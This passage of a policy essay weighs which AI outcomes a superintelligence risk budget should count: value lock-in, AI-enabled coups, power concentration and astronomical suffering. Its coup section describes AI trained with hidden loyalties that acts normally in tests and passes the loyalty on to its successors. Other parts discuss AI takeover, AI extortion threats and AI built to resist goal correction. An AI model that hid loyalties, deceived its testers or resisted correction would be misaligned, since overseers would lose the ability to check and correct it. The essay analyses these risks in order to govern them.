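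On his Econlib blog in 2008, Caplan repeated the chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century, or half of a 1% threshold. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes wouldn't be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate didn't require a perpetual regime, so part of the disagreement comes from estimating different outcomes.

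### How AI could make a regime last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine what has ended past regimes and ask whether AI could remove those causes. They conclude that AI at roughly human level would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

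A regime would first have to record its values in enough detail to answer questions its founders never considered. Written laws are too brief for this. For example, we can't find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about moral problems created by new technology. But a regime could store a whole AI mind that had discussed a wide range of unusual cases with the founders, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's brain, and consult it whenever a new question came up.

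The regime would then have to preserve this mind without errors. A digital mind consists of numbers, so the regime could keep several copies and go with the majority wherever they differed. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The majority of three copies is then wrong about once in 3,400, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Every two further copies make an error roughly 30 times rarer. These figures require the errors to be independent, and an earthquake could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the regime would also keep copies far apart. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

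The regime would also need AI systems that shared its goals. Nobody has solved this alignment problem, but Finnveden and his co-authors think an easier version would be enough. The regime would need only human-level systems, and without rivals it could use slow, expensive methods to check them.

Even a well-aligned system might change its values as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could restart the original version for each important decision, describe the situation to several copies in different ways, and see whether they agreed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. A very cautious regime could forbid philosophy, or stop all technological progress so that fewer new questions arose.

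Finally, the regime would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. A world government with AI soldiers would face neither foreign invasion nor mutiny. It would still need enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space. MacAskill thinks a dictator with such technology would probably create a population designed to support him, so the regime might not need this surveillance for long.

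*AGI and Lock-in* presents storage and defense against rivals as more solid parts of this argument than alignment and the prevention of drift. It finds no credible objection to total stability, but it can't rule out every way an AI's values might change.

A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. It could be secure for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure the next 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If its chance of losing power were 10% in the first decade and halved with each new period while the periods doubled in length, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than 1 in 30,000.

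Assessors who look only at the first decade may not be able to tell a regime that will become permanent from one that won't. A budget should therefore count a takeover that will probably become permanent, even if the technology to make it permanent doesn't exist yet.

### Whether anything lasts that long

Many people doubt that anything we do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, could have predictable effects in the very distant future. They expect the effects to "wash out", because civilization has always been changing and hardly anything has lasted. If they are right, drafters can leave lock-in out of the budget.

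MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that constant change can end. His better argument is that the causes of past change, such as death, rebellion, foreign rivals and new inventions, could all disappear. Inventions would stop causing upheaval once people had discovered nearly everything.

He also accuses the skeptics of inconsistency. If AIs killed or disempowered humanity, they would probably build a civilization. Calling that outcome worse in the long run means comparing two civilizations, as people also do when they ask whether the world would be better under American or Chinese dominance. Skeptics can't rely on the first comparison while calling the second hopeless. This is a good reply to longtermists who count AI takeover but not lock-in by people. It has less force against someone with a person-affecting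 view, who counts AI takeover because it harms people alive at the time.

A regime could lock in its own values for a long time even if all societies that think hard enough about ethics would eventually reach the same conclusions. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that institutions that keep studying philosophy might converge in this way. But a regime could refuse to study it, and one that feared change would have a strong reason to refuse.

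MacAskill thinks the "expected variance" in the future's value, a measure of how widely that value could still vary, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance also falls when something good becomes permanent, so a drafter can't enter that figure in a risk budget as the probability of a bad outcome.

### How a few people could seize power

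Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, because soldiers had to follow orders and officials had to keep the country running. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine what happens when AI systems can do that work. They worry about AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Hadshar's article explains how each could lead to a coup. A government might train military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law, and the head of state could then order it to seize power. Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. An AI company's leaders might train a system to serve them secretly while it behaved normally in tests. If that system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems an army used. A small group with exclusive access would have far better strategic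 advice than everyone else, and could hack other people's systems or quickly build a secret army.

Mature democracies have almost never had coups, and Hadshar hopes that armies will be cautious about using autonomous weapons. But competition between great powers could push armies to hurry. Plotters also might not need to control a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene.

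Power could also become concentrated without a coup, so an entry that counted only coups would miss some cases. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might grow until it was richer than the rest of the world combined. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America where elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control of the armed forces could fail, cites research finding that democracies now erode more often through leaders who expand their own powers than through classic coups.

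A risk budget could also count too much as extreme power concentration. Hadshar points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. Someone who seized one country would still be a long way from controlling the world. If superintelligence had a 4% chance of enabling a coup in a major country, and a quarter of such coups led to permanent control of the world, the budget should count a 1% risk from power concentration.

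### Takeover by AI and takeover by people

The main reason to count these outcomes is that successful alignment doesn't prevent them. Even an AI that obeys its owner perfectly will seize power for its owner if asked. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post about routes to AI disasters, lists "successful alignment to bad values" among the ways an AI-enabled coup could lead to totalitarianism.

Progress in alignment could make a coup more likely. Hadshar observes that people who want power may hesitate to use an AI that might turn on them. Among other remedies, she suggests training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, which could reduce both the risk of a coup and the risk of AI turning on people. But under a budget that counted only extinction and rule by AI, developers would get no more credit for this than for training AI to obey the chief executive.

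Governments face a related choice when they decide how many projects to allow. A single project would have no competitors, so it could take its time over safety, and fewer people could misuse its technology. It would also have enormous power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if the first project to build artificial general intelligence went on to superintelligence very quickly, it might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended to create one.

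Researchers who have studied whether to centralize AGI development disagree less than one might expect. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* calls the overall effect of centralizing very unclear, but its best guess is that centralizing would be bad because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about centralized power, still accepts that separate projects might find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

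Suppose that merging several projects into one would cut the risk of permanent rule by AI from 3% to 1% but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship from 1% to 4%. If the budget counted only rule by AI, the merger would appear to cut risk by two percentage points. If it counted both, the total would rise from 4% to 5%. Counting both shows that the merger trades one risk for the other, but drafters may need a separate limit on each to prevent such trades.

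The risks of takeover by people and takeover by AI can also rise together. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader disputed the claim that takeover by people reduces the chance of AI takeover and the chance of no takeover equally. The reader argued that plotters who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with the job and couldn't easily use humans to control it, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself. The reader therefore thought the chance of no takeover would fall disproportionately.

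### Reasons to leave them out

One objection to counting these outcomes is that they depend more on politics than on the AI system. The same model might be harmless in a country with strong courts but help create a tyranny in one without them. Developers can test whether a model disobeys instructions, but not how a future president will act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. An assessor would also have to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

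This makes the risk harder to estimate but no smaller. A safety review of a nuclear plant covers its operators and guards as well as its reactor. A review of superintelligence could likewise cover who can give the system orders, who can inspect its training, and whether one person could order it to use force. A project might fail this part of the review and pass later by improving its rules without changing the model.

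The baseline is harder to set, since much of the danger might remain under a ban on superintelligence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that superintelligence isn't important to their argument, because human-level AI would be enough to make a regime last. But they assume the regime already dominates the world, and superintelligence could create that dominance by giving one project a decisive lead over everyone else. The budget should count the part of the risk that comes from this lead.

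These outcomes are also contested. If the treaty mentioned "authoritarian rule", governments would argue about which of them the term described. Drafters can reduce this problem by describing who can remove the rulers instead of naming an ideology. Some people would still object that concentrated power might turn out well. Hadshar sets out the best arguments for this view: AI might make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it, rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture people, and decent people might take power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race.

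She doesn't find these arguments compelling. Rulers whose position was secure would also have no reason to keep their promises, and people willing to seize power often have other bad traits. MacAskill mentions sadism and psychopathy, and worries about a dictator who tortures enemies for entertainment. Even a kind dictator could leave the world stuck with one person's moral mistakes.

The moral views give different reasons for counting these outcomes. On the total view, both matter mainly because a permanent mistake could waste most of the future's value. On the person-affecting view, tyranny counts because people alive now would live under it. Lock-in counts for much less if everyone now alive likes the chosen values, because its victims would mostly be people whose existence depends on what we decide. On a suffering-focused view, both outcomes count to the extent that the rulers or the fixed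 values would cause severe suffering.

Lock-in can also be good. Most people would be glad if slavery stayed illegal forever. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that guaranteeing some basic human rights for a very long time might be good, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from locking in later. MacAskill notes that keeping the future open can seem reckless, since it leaves some risk that fascists will take over one day.

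Methods that preserve good values would also preserve bad ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it won't use advanced AI to trample on them. One idea is to build AI that will never help violate another state's sovereignty or help build a successor that would. The paper warns that someone could use the same technology to lock in malicious principles. Building such AI would also involve deliberately suppressing people's ability to change its goals, an ability researchers often consider necessary for preventing accidents.

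A permanent ban on slavery shows why even a good principle should stay open to correction. Suppose AI systems enforced a ban that covered only human beings. If conscious machines existed later, the ban wouldn't protect them, and nobody could extend it. Today's bans last because people support them, and legislators can still improve the wording. The budget should count losing the ability to make such changes, but not laws that last because each generation chooses to keep them.

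### Three criteria

These arguments are reasons to judge each case by how permanent it is, how many people it excludes from decisions, and whether anyone can still correct a mistake.

Drafters can define permanence using the limit suggested for disempowerment, which is a chance of recovery below 5% within a thousand years. Ord prefers to ask what happens when a regime ends. In a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, he writes that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if escape is possible, provided that it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. If it leaves all our chances of success open once it ends, he calls it "a dark age in our story". Requiring permanence excludes dark ages, which can be terrible. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. Drafters who want to count such a regime on a global scale should add an entry for mass deaths instead of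 broadening the definition of "permanent".

Exclusion concerns how many people have a real say over laws, the use of force and the distribution of resources. *AGI and World Government* argues that a coalition of democracies would bring most of the gain in moral diversity. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while then including all eight billion people multiplies it by only 80. That is a reasonable point about diversity, but such a coalition would still exclude the other 7.9 billion people.

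The means of correction include elections, courts, strikes, revolts and emigration. AI could weaken several of these at once. A strike, for example, achieves nothing when machines do all the work. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people can't "vote with their feet" against a government that rules everywhere. States have often divided their armed forces to make coups harder, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies the same idea to control over computing. Dividing control helps only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery, so an assessor could list the remaining means of correction and ask whether one group could disable them all.

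Value lock-in and extreme power concentration both require that the outcome be permanent and that people have lost the ability to correct it. Power concentration also requires that most people be excluded from decisions. An entry for power concentration might read: "A small group decides laws, the use of force and the distribution of resources for most of humanity, nobody outside the group can remove or overrule it, and the chance of this ending within a thousand years is below 5%." An entry for lock-in might read: "People can no longer change a basic law or goal of their society, even if a large majority wants to after free debate, and the chance of regaining that ability within a thousand years is below 5%."

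The lock-in entry would also cover AIs built to love their dictator, because they could never hold the free debate that the entry requires. It would need a severity test too, so that trivial permanent outcomes, such as a calendar that can never be changed, don't count against the budget.

### Three test cases

| Case | Permanent? | Excludes most people? | Correction lost? | Count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
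| One-party world state | Probably, if AI systems enforce its rule | Yes | Yes, if the party controls the courts and all armed force | Yes, as power concentration |
| Binding world constitution | Only if nobody can amend it | Not if everyone can vote | Depends on the rules for amendment | Only if nobody can amend it |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | By design | Depends on who can repeal it | Only if nobody can repeal it | Not against superintelligence; it belongs in the baseline |

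A one-party world state is the closest case to the one Caplan feared. It would have no foreign rivals, but if human soldiers and officials still ran it, a new leader might relax the system or a faction might rebel. Its chance of ending within a thousand years would then probably be well above 5%. AI soldiers and officials could greatly reduce that chance. A party with a hundred million members could still be a small group's tool if the members couldn't replace its leaders, so the party's size doesn't settle the question of exclusion.

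A binding world constitution could be a serious lock-in even if a freely elected assembly wrote it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a constitution could last for an extremely long time, because no other state would compete with it and AI could enforce it. Whether it should count against the risk budget depends largely on the rules for amendment. A constitution that two-thirds of voters could amend would remain open to correction, though slowly, but one that AI systems protected against every amendment would count, however good it seemed when people adopted it.

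Founders could avoid much of this danger by making the first arrangement temporary. *AGI and World Government* recommends that a coalition building artificial general intelligence renegotiate its rules after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. It also recommends giving each country a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country that could create digital citizens might outvote everyone else. Fixed shares could become unfair as populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate.

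A permanent ban on superintelligence is itself a lock-in, because it is meant to close off one future for good. It might also need strong enforcement. In a severe case, the authorities might monitor every large computer and punish anyone who argued for repeal. Caplan warned in 2008 that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, which might turn out to be the greater danger. If assessors left the harms of a ban out of the baseline, they would compare superintelligence with an unrealistically safe alternative.

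The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues isn't permanent in this sense, though either the United States or China could block any change to it indefinitely. A conditional ban would also be permanent in effect if its drafters counted so many outcomes against the risk budget, or set the threshold so low, that no project could ever pass. In that case, they should be ready to defend it as a permanent ban.

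## Deciding whether astronomical suffering counts

A badly worded entry for astronomical suffering could make a risk budget impossible to meet, because a large enough civilization would contain an enormous number of miserable lives even if nearly everyone in it was happy. But ignoring the outcome would also be a mistake, because a future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all, and a budget that treats extinction as the worst case leaves out that difference.

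### How much suffering is astronomical

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". The current text, last edited in 2019, defines "significant" relative to the suffering we should expect in the future. Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) instead requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Baumann's standard is easier to use because we know more about the past than about the future.

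The threshold is also very high. People now kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, many of them after miserable lives in factory farms. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, says even this doesn't qualify, because suffering would have to exceed its present level by several orders of magnitude.

A very large future could meet the definition of an s-risk and still be wonderful for almost everyone. Althaus and Gloor say that an event that added 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones would be an s-risk. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, or less than one person in today's population. A treaty that copied this definition would forbid a future far happier than any society in history.

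*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) distinguishes three grades of outcome. The last column gives the paper's account of classical utilitarianism, a form of the total view in which equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out.

| Grade | What has to happen | Classical utilitarian verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, a fraction of the population suffers more than all of Earth's history | Bad, but acceptable if it is the price of even more happiness |
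| Net suffering | At some time, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones | Bad, but acceptable if enough happy lives follow |
| Net suffering across all generations | Mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among everyone who will ever live | Never acceptable |

The probability depends greatly on which grade a drafter chooses. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks* says the future will very likely contain some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has seen, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely. A budget that counted the first grade might therefore forbid almost any project that led to a large population, while a budget limited to the third would require assessors to add up every life that will ever exist.

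### Below the zero point

Many people think some fates are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom said that relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying. These were mostly predictions about conditions the patients had not experienced, and people can adapt to a lot. Residents of the Calcutta slums, for example, report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders would expect. The choices of people who ask for euthanasia are better evidence that some lives are worse than none.

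A whole civilization could suffer a similar fate. In Sotala and Gloor's simplest scoring, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0. On such a scale, extinction scores 0 and a world where most lives are miserable scores below 0. If the future is now worth 100, extinction would mean a loss of 100, while a terrible future worth −200 would mean a loss of 300, three times as much. Greaves's definition would count both outcomes as existential catastrophes, but a budget that only added up their probabilities would give them equal weight.

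A budget that counted only extinction could reward developers for making things worse. Suppose an AI system has a 3% chance of killing everyone. Its developer retrains it to keep humans alive above all else, which cuts that chance to 0.8%. Of the probability removed, 1.7 percentage points go to good futures and 0.5 to futures in which the AI keeps people alive in misery they can't escape. A 1% limit on extinction risk would forbid the original system but permit the retrained one.

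For that half a percentage point, the retraining did harm however bad the misery is, because it replaced an empty future with a worse one. Whether the retraining was worthwhile overall depends on how far below zero the terrible futures are. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives a more ordinary example. Disaster shelters might help humanity survive, but they could make the future worse on average if survivors rebuilt civilization with worse values and more dangerous arms races.

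*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Taken literally, this could rule out deflecting an asteroid, because the people saved might have descendants who caused astronomical suffering. The rule is more useful for choosing between safeguards. Some of Knutsson's own examples, such as avoiding great wars, would reduce the risks of both extinction and large-scale suffering.

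Extinction and astronomical suffering can happen together, since an AI that killed every human could then create vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. A budget should count such a future once, as astronomical suffering, because recording it as extinction would hide the suffering, which is the worse part.

### Four routes

Baumann describes his examples of s-risks as "informed guesses" and doesn't claim they are the most likely. Some s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, would need no technology, but he finds these less worrying and superintelligence wouldn't cause them. Four other routes matter more for a risk budget.

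Suffering could be a by-product of useful work, as it is in factory farming. Pain evolved to guide behavior and may be one of the simplest ways to do it, so a superintelligence that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel pain. Sotala and Gloor suggest that the superintelligence would have less reason to give them pleasure. They cite a theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that wanted only obedient workers might not need them to form friendships. It might also study human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, and then delete them.

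One reply is that people are "not evil, just lazy", a phrase Sotala and Gloor quote from another writer, so cruelty lasts only while it is the easiest way to get something. If growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, factory farming could end without any improvement in morals. This is encouraging only if the cheapest method is painless. Nick Bostrom has pointed out that anxious or unhappy digital workers might be the most productive, while the economist Robin Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy. A superintelligence could perhaps design workers motivated only by different degrees of pleasure, but it would need a reason to look for such a design.

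Human cruelty could also lead to astronomical suffering. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggests that fanatics may be even more worrying than sadists, because they can believe that making wrongdoers suffer is morally good, and may regard most of humanity as wrongdoers. A permanent dictator could act on such a belief, but cruelty doesn't require one. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the creators of the first superintelligence give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used a planet for torture, there would be about 8,000 such planets, even though the AI had done exactly what its creators asked.

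Conflict between AI systems could cause suffering even if none of them wanted it for its own sake. If one system cares about suffering and its rival doesn't, the rival can threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds unless it gets its way, so compassion could make an AI a better target for extortion. The suffering would happen if the first system refused and the rival carried out the threat.

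The last route is a near miss, in which an AI learns human values almost correctly. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have little reason to create people, but one whose goal was to create trillions of human lives, and which had a single value badly wrong, might make all of those people live with the consequences. In Victorian London, some people opposed anesthesia during childbirth because they thought it might cause "lascivious" dreams. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI that learned its values from history could give too much weight to ideas like this and too little to pain.

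### Superintelligence as a remedy

Superintelligence could also prevent astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with no rivals and the right values could stop cruelty and keep competition from forcing everyone to accept miserable conditions. They expect most work on alignment to reduce s-risks too, because most people don't want a future full of suffering. But DiGiovanni writes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. The example of the private planets supports the claim that it isn't sufficient.

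If a budget limits added risk, assessors have to subtract the suffering that superintelligence would prevent from the suffering it would cause, so the added risk could in principle be negative. But astronomical suffering probably requires digital minds or the settlement of space, and a ban on superintelligence would probably delay both for a long time. The baseline risk therefore seems low during a temporary ban, which leaves little for superintelligence to prevent. The comparison is much less clear over thousands of years.

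### Yudkowsky's argument for separation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI's design should be very different from any design that could cause an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. Suppose an AI contained a complete description of human values and tried to satisfy them as fully as possible. If a single error reversed its goal, it would try to create the worst possible world by our standards. The description would also show an extortionist what to threaten. An AI without that description couldn't aim at the worst world, so the same error would probably do nothing worse than kill everyone.

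One apparent solution is to give the AI a decoy, something harmless that it regards as the worst possible outcome, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a certain code on it. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would then fill the universe with these pieces of paper. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because the AI would realize that the paper mattered only because its goals included it, and would leave the decoy out of its successors.

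He prefers early AI systems that do limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those their operators have approved. The people who label training examples could also mark death and fates worse than death simply as "bad", so that the AI wouldn't learn to tell them apart. The main drawback is that developers would have to give up on teaching early systems everything humans value.

An AI with a less complete picture of human values might also make more ordinary mistakes, including fatal ones. Suppose one design has a 0.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% risk of astronomical suffering, while a separated design has a 1.1% risk of extinction and almost no risk of astronomical suffering. A 1% limit on extinction risk would permit the first design and forbid the second. Yudkowsky's reasoning favors the second if the suffering would be bad enough. He thinks even tiny probabilities of such outcomes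 are worth avoiding. He also thinks developers can stay further from them than from ordinary catastrophes, because an AI powerful enough to save the world will always be close to one that could destroy it, whereas the worst outcomes seem to require an AI that aims at them.

That last claim is doubtful if suffering can be a by-product. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that an indifferent AI would use a process that involved suffering for even the slightest benefit, so one such process would be enough to cause it. Part of the disagreement may be about who would suffer. Most AI goals would give a system no reason to keep humans alive and torture them, but many goals might give it a reason to build new minds, and separation protects those minds less.

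The strictest version of Yudkowsky's advice is also hard to follow now. Leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they have detailed information about what people dread. Developers could still try to keep that information out of the systems' goals.

### How much priority suffering should have

Suffering-focused views differ on how much priority to give suffering. DiGiovanni describes some on which a great amount of good can make up for an increase in suffering, and others on which no amount of happiness can make up for the worst kinds. On the second type, the only acceptable added risk of the worst suffering is zero. No project could prove that it met this limit, so the budget would work as a permanent ban. Supporters of the ban would still have to show that a world without superintelligence had a lower risk of such suffering.

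Classical utilitarians accept some suffering in exchange for enough happiness. Many other people would require much more happiness for the same suffering. A strict person-affecting view oddly gives astronomical suffering little weight, because most of the victims would be minds that don't exist yet and might never exist. Many people avoid this result by adding an asymmetry, under which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

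Knutsson raises a different objection to trading suffering for happiness. It may be right to drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, even though this slightly increases the risk to pedestrians, but it would be wrong to take the same risk just to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. He also points out that the victims in a terrible future would probably not be the same individuals as the people who would have been happy in a good one, and that none of them can consent. The objection is much stronger against building superintelligence to fill the universe with happy people than against building it to cure people who are already ill.

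Drafters don't have to settle these disputes to include astronomical suffering in the budget. It is bad on almost every moral view that gives any weight to suffering, and the disagreements are about what we should give up to prevent it. DiGiovanni argues that this gives people who are unsure which moral view is correct a good reason to reduce the risk, even if it isn't the top priority on the view they find most plausible.

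The same uncertainty can also support putting survival first, because humanity can correct its moral mistakes only if it still exists. DiGiovanni replies that futures with astronomical suffering also tend to be ones that typical human values no longer shape, so nobody could correct the mistake there either. Both arguments seem sound, and together they support counting both extinction and astronomical suffering.

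### Published estimates

The published estimates are vague and contradict each other. None of those below includes a number. Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks comparable in probability to extinction. DiGiovanni, who also wants to give s-risks high priority, thinks the worst ones are much less likely than extinction. 80,000 Hours agrees with him but says nobody knows how likely they are, partly because so few people work on the problem (fewer than 50, by its estimate).

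Expert surveys don't estimate the probability of astronomical suffering, because they ask about other outcomes. The survey question quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but not suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay reports that some prominent effective altruists expect a million times more happiness than suffering in the future, a ratio the essay describes as far too high. Even if the ratio were right, an assessor couldn't use it to work out how likely a terrible future is.

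There are reasonable arguments that astronomical suffering is unlikely. Most people want happiness for themselves and others, and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote "AGI and Lock-in", has argued that if future civilizations could produce happiness as efficiently as suffering, even a weak preference for happiness might leave more happiness than suffering overall. If he is right, net suffering is less likely, but a mostly happy future could still contain an astronomical amount of suffering.

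The main argument for a higher probability is that there are many possible routes to astronomical suffering. If ten independent routes each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1%. But an assessor could get the same total from twenty routes at 0.05% each, and it is easy to think of more routes and hard to show that any of them has a probability as low as 0.01%. The calculation is a reason not to dismiss the risk, but it can't establish whether a project meets a 1% threshold.

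Critics could conclude that the danger is too speculative to govern policy. That would be a good reason not to use an invented number to decide whether to build superintelligence. It would be a weaker reason to ignore the danger completely, because some precautions, such as refusing to build systems that carry out threats, would require little sacrifice and might also prevent ordinary disasters.

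### If digital minds can't suffer

Much of the risk depends on whether digital minds can suffer. Computers could eventually run far more minds than any planet could feed, and most of the by-product route involves digital minds. Sotala and Gloor note that the simpler the programs that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create large numbers of them by accident. If no program can suffer, the main victims would be humans and animals, and their suffering would probably reach an astronomical scale only if they were spread across many planets.

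An assessor could put this uncertainty into the estimate. Suppose there is a 2% chance that superintelligence would create trillions of digital minds in conditions that would be terrible for any being able to suffer, and a 20% chance that these minds could suffer. The risk is then 0.4%. But the 20% would be little more than a guess, and governments could choose it to get the answer they wanted.

As with machines that might replace humans, drafters could instead count the creation of such minds as a bad outcome unless scientists have ruled out that the minds suffer. The full 2% risk would then count against the budget. If the minds couldn't suffer, this rule might forbid a harmless project and prevent all its benefits.

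### What an assessor could check

An entry for the budget might read: "Most living humans, or at least 70 trillion beings that people or AI systems have created and that may be able to suffer, spend most of their lives in severe suffering they cannot end." Seventy trillion is a thousand times the number of land animals that people kill for meat each year. That threshold counts only created beings, so it leaves out wild animals, which may already number more than 70 trillion if insects can suffer.

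The misery of eight billion people would not be astronomical in Baumann's sense. The entry lists it separately because it might otherwise count as disempowerment, just like a comfortable life under AI rule. The suffering doesn't have to be permanent to fall under the entry, since even a short period could contain more suffering than all of history.

Assessors can't observe a future like this in advance, but they can examine some of the conditions that would make it more likely.

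| Route | What assessors could examine now | What they can't assess yet |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of useful work | Whether the project's rules protect animals and possible digital minds | Whether pain would be the cheapest way to control advanced workers |
| Cruelty | Whether anyone could create large numbers of minds without oversight | What future owners would want to do |
| Conflict | Whether the system makes threats in simulated disputes and carries them out | How superintelligent systems would bargain with each other |
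| Near miss | Whether a small error in the system's goals leads to extreme behavior | Whether tests on weaker systems predict what a superintelligence would do |

Assessors could also ask what the system does when its main safeguards fail. Sotala and Gloor propose a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the main goal fails safety checks. It could be as modest as giving people more time to solve the alignment problem. "Reduce suffering" would be a risky fallback if the system had rivals, because they could extort the system by threatening to cause suffering.

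These checks cover only the routes people have already thought of. Baumann compares us to medieval scholars, who could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, and says all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of the risk. A government could reasonably refuse permission to a project that failed the checks, but it shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that the risk is below 1% or any other number.

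## How each added outcome changes the threshold

Suppose a treaty permits superintelligence once the risk of extinction is at most 1%, and a new member then insists that permanent dictatorship must count too. If the limit stays at 1%, the test becomes harder to pass. A project with a 0.8% risk of extinction and a 0.5% risk of dictatorship would have passed before, but now it fails because its total risk is 1.3%.

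Some members might want a stricter treaty. Others could object that they accepted a threshold as low as 1% only because extinction is so bad, and that the threshold should be higher if milder outcomes also count. If they think dictatorship is half as bad as extinction and expect it to make up half of a typical project's risk, with extinction making up the rest, the average counted outcome is 75% as bad as extinction. A threshold of 1.33% would then allow the same expected harm as a 1% threshold for extinction alone. Adding an outcome worse than extinction lowers the threshold. If astronomical suffering is ten times as bad as extinction and makes up a tenth of the risk, with extinction making up the rest, the threshold should fall to about 0.53%.

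A single adjusted number works only if projects have the expected mix of risks. The project in the example would pass at 1.33%, but extinction makes up more than half of its risk, so its expected harm equals that of a 1.05% chance of extinction. Badness weights avoid this problem by adjusting each outcome separately.

Drafters who add milder outcomes to a list can easily forget that this makes the average outcome less severe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, which covers far more than extinction, but it has a single variable for the harm from losing control, and its examples of that harm are the collapse of civilization and human extinction. If a government thought that extinction accounted for 5 of the 15 percentage points and that everything else was half as bad, the expected harm would be 10% of the harm from extinction. The model would give 15%, which overstates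 that government's reasons to pause.

### Classes that don't overlap

Drafters can't add up the probabilities of the outcomes on their list, because one future may include several of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilization, and the loss of human agency. If everyone dies, all three have happened. The relevant risk is the probability that at least one of them happens.

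Suppose an assessor gives extinction a probability of 1%, permanent loss of civilization 1.5% and permanent loss of agency 3%, and includes extinction in all three figures. The sum is 5.5%. But suppose also that in 0.2% of futures people survive and lose both civilization and agency. The true total is then 3.3%, made up as follows:

- 1% for extinction
- 0.5% for survivors whose civilization never recovers
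- 1.8% for survivors who keep a working civilization but have no say in it

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome gives a risk of 5.4%, but this doesn't help either, because it treats the three outcomes as independent when they often share a cause.

One solution is to put the outcomes in order and assign each future to the first description that fits. For three outcomes A, B and C, the total is

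P(A) + P(B but not A) + P(C but neither A nor B)

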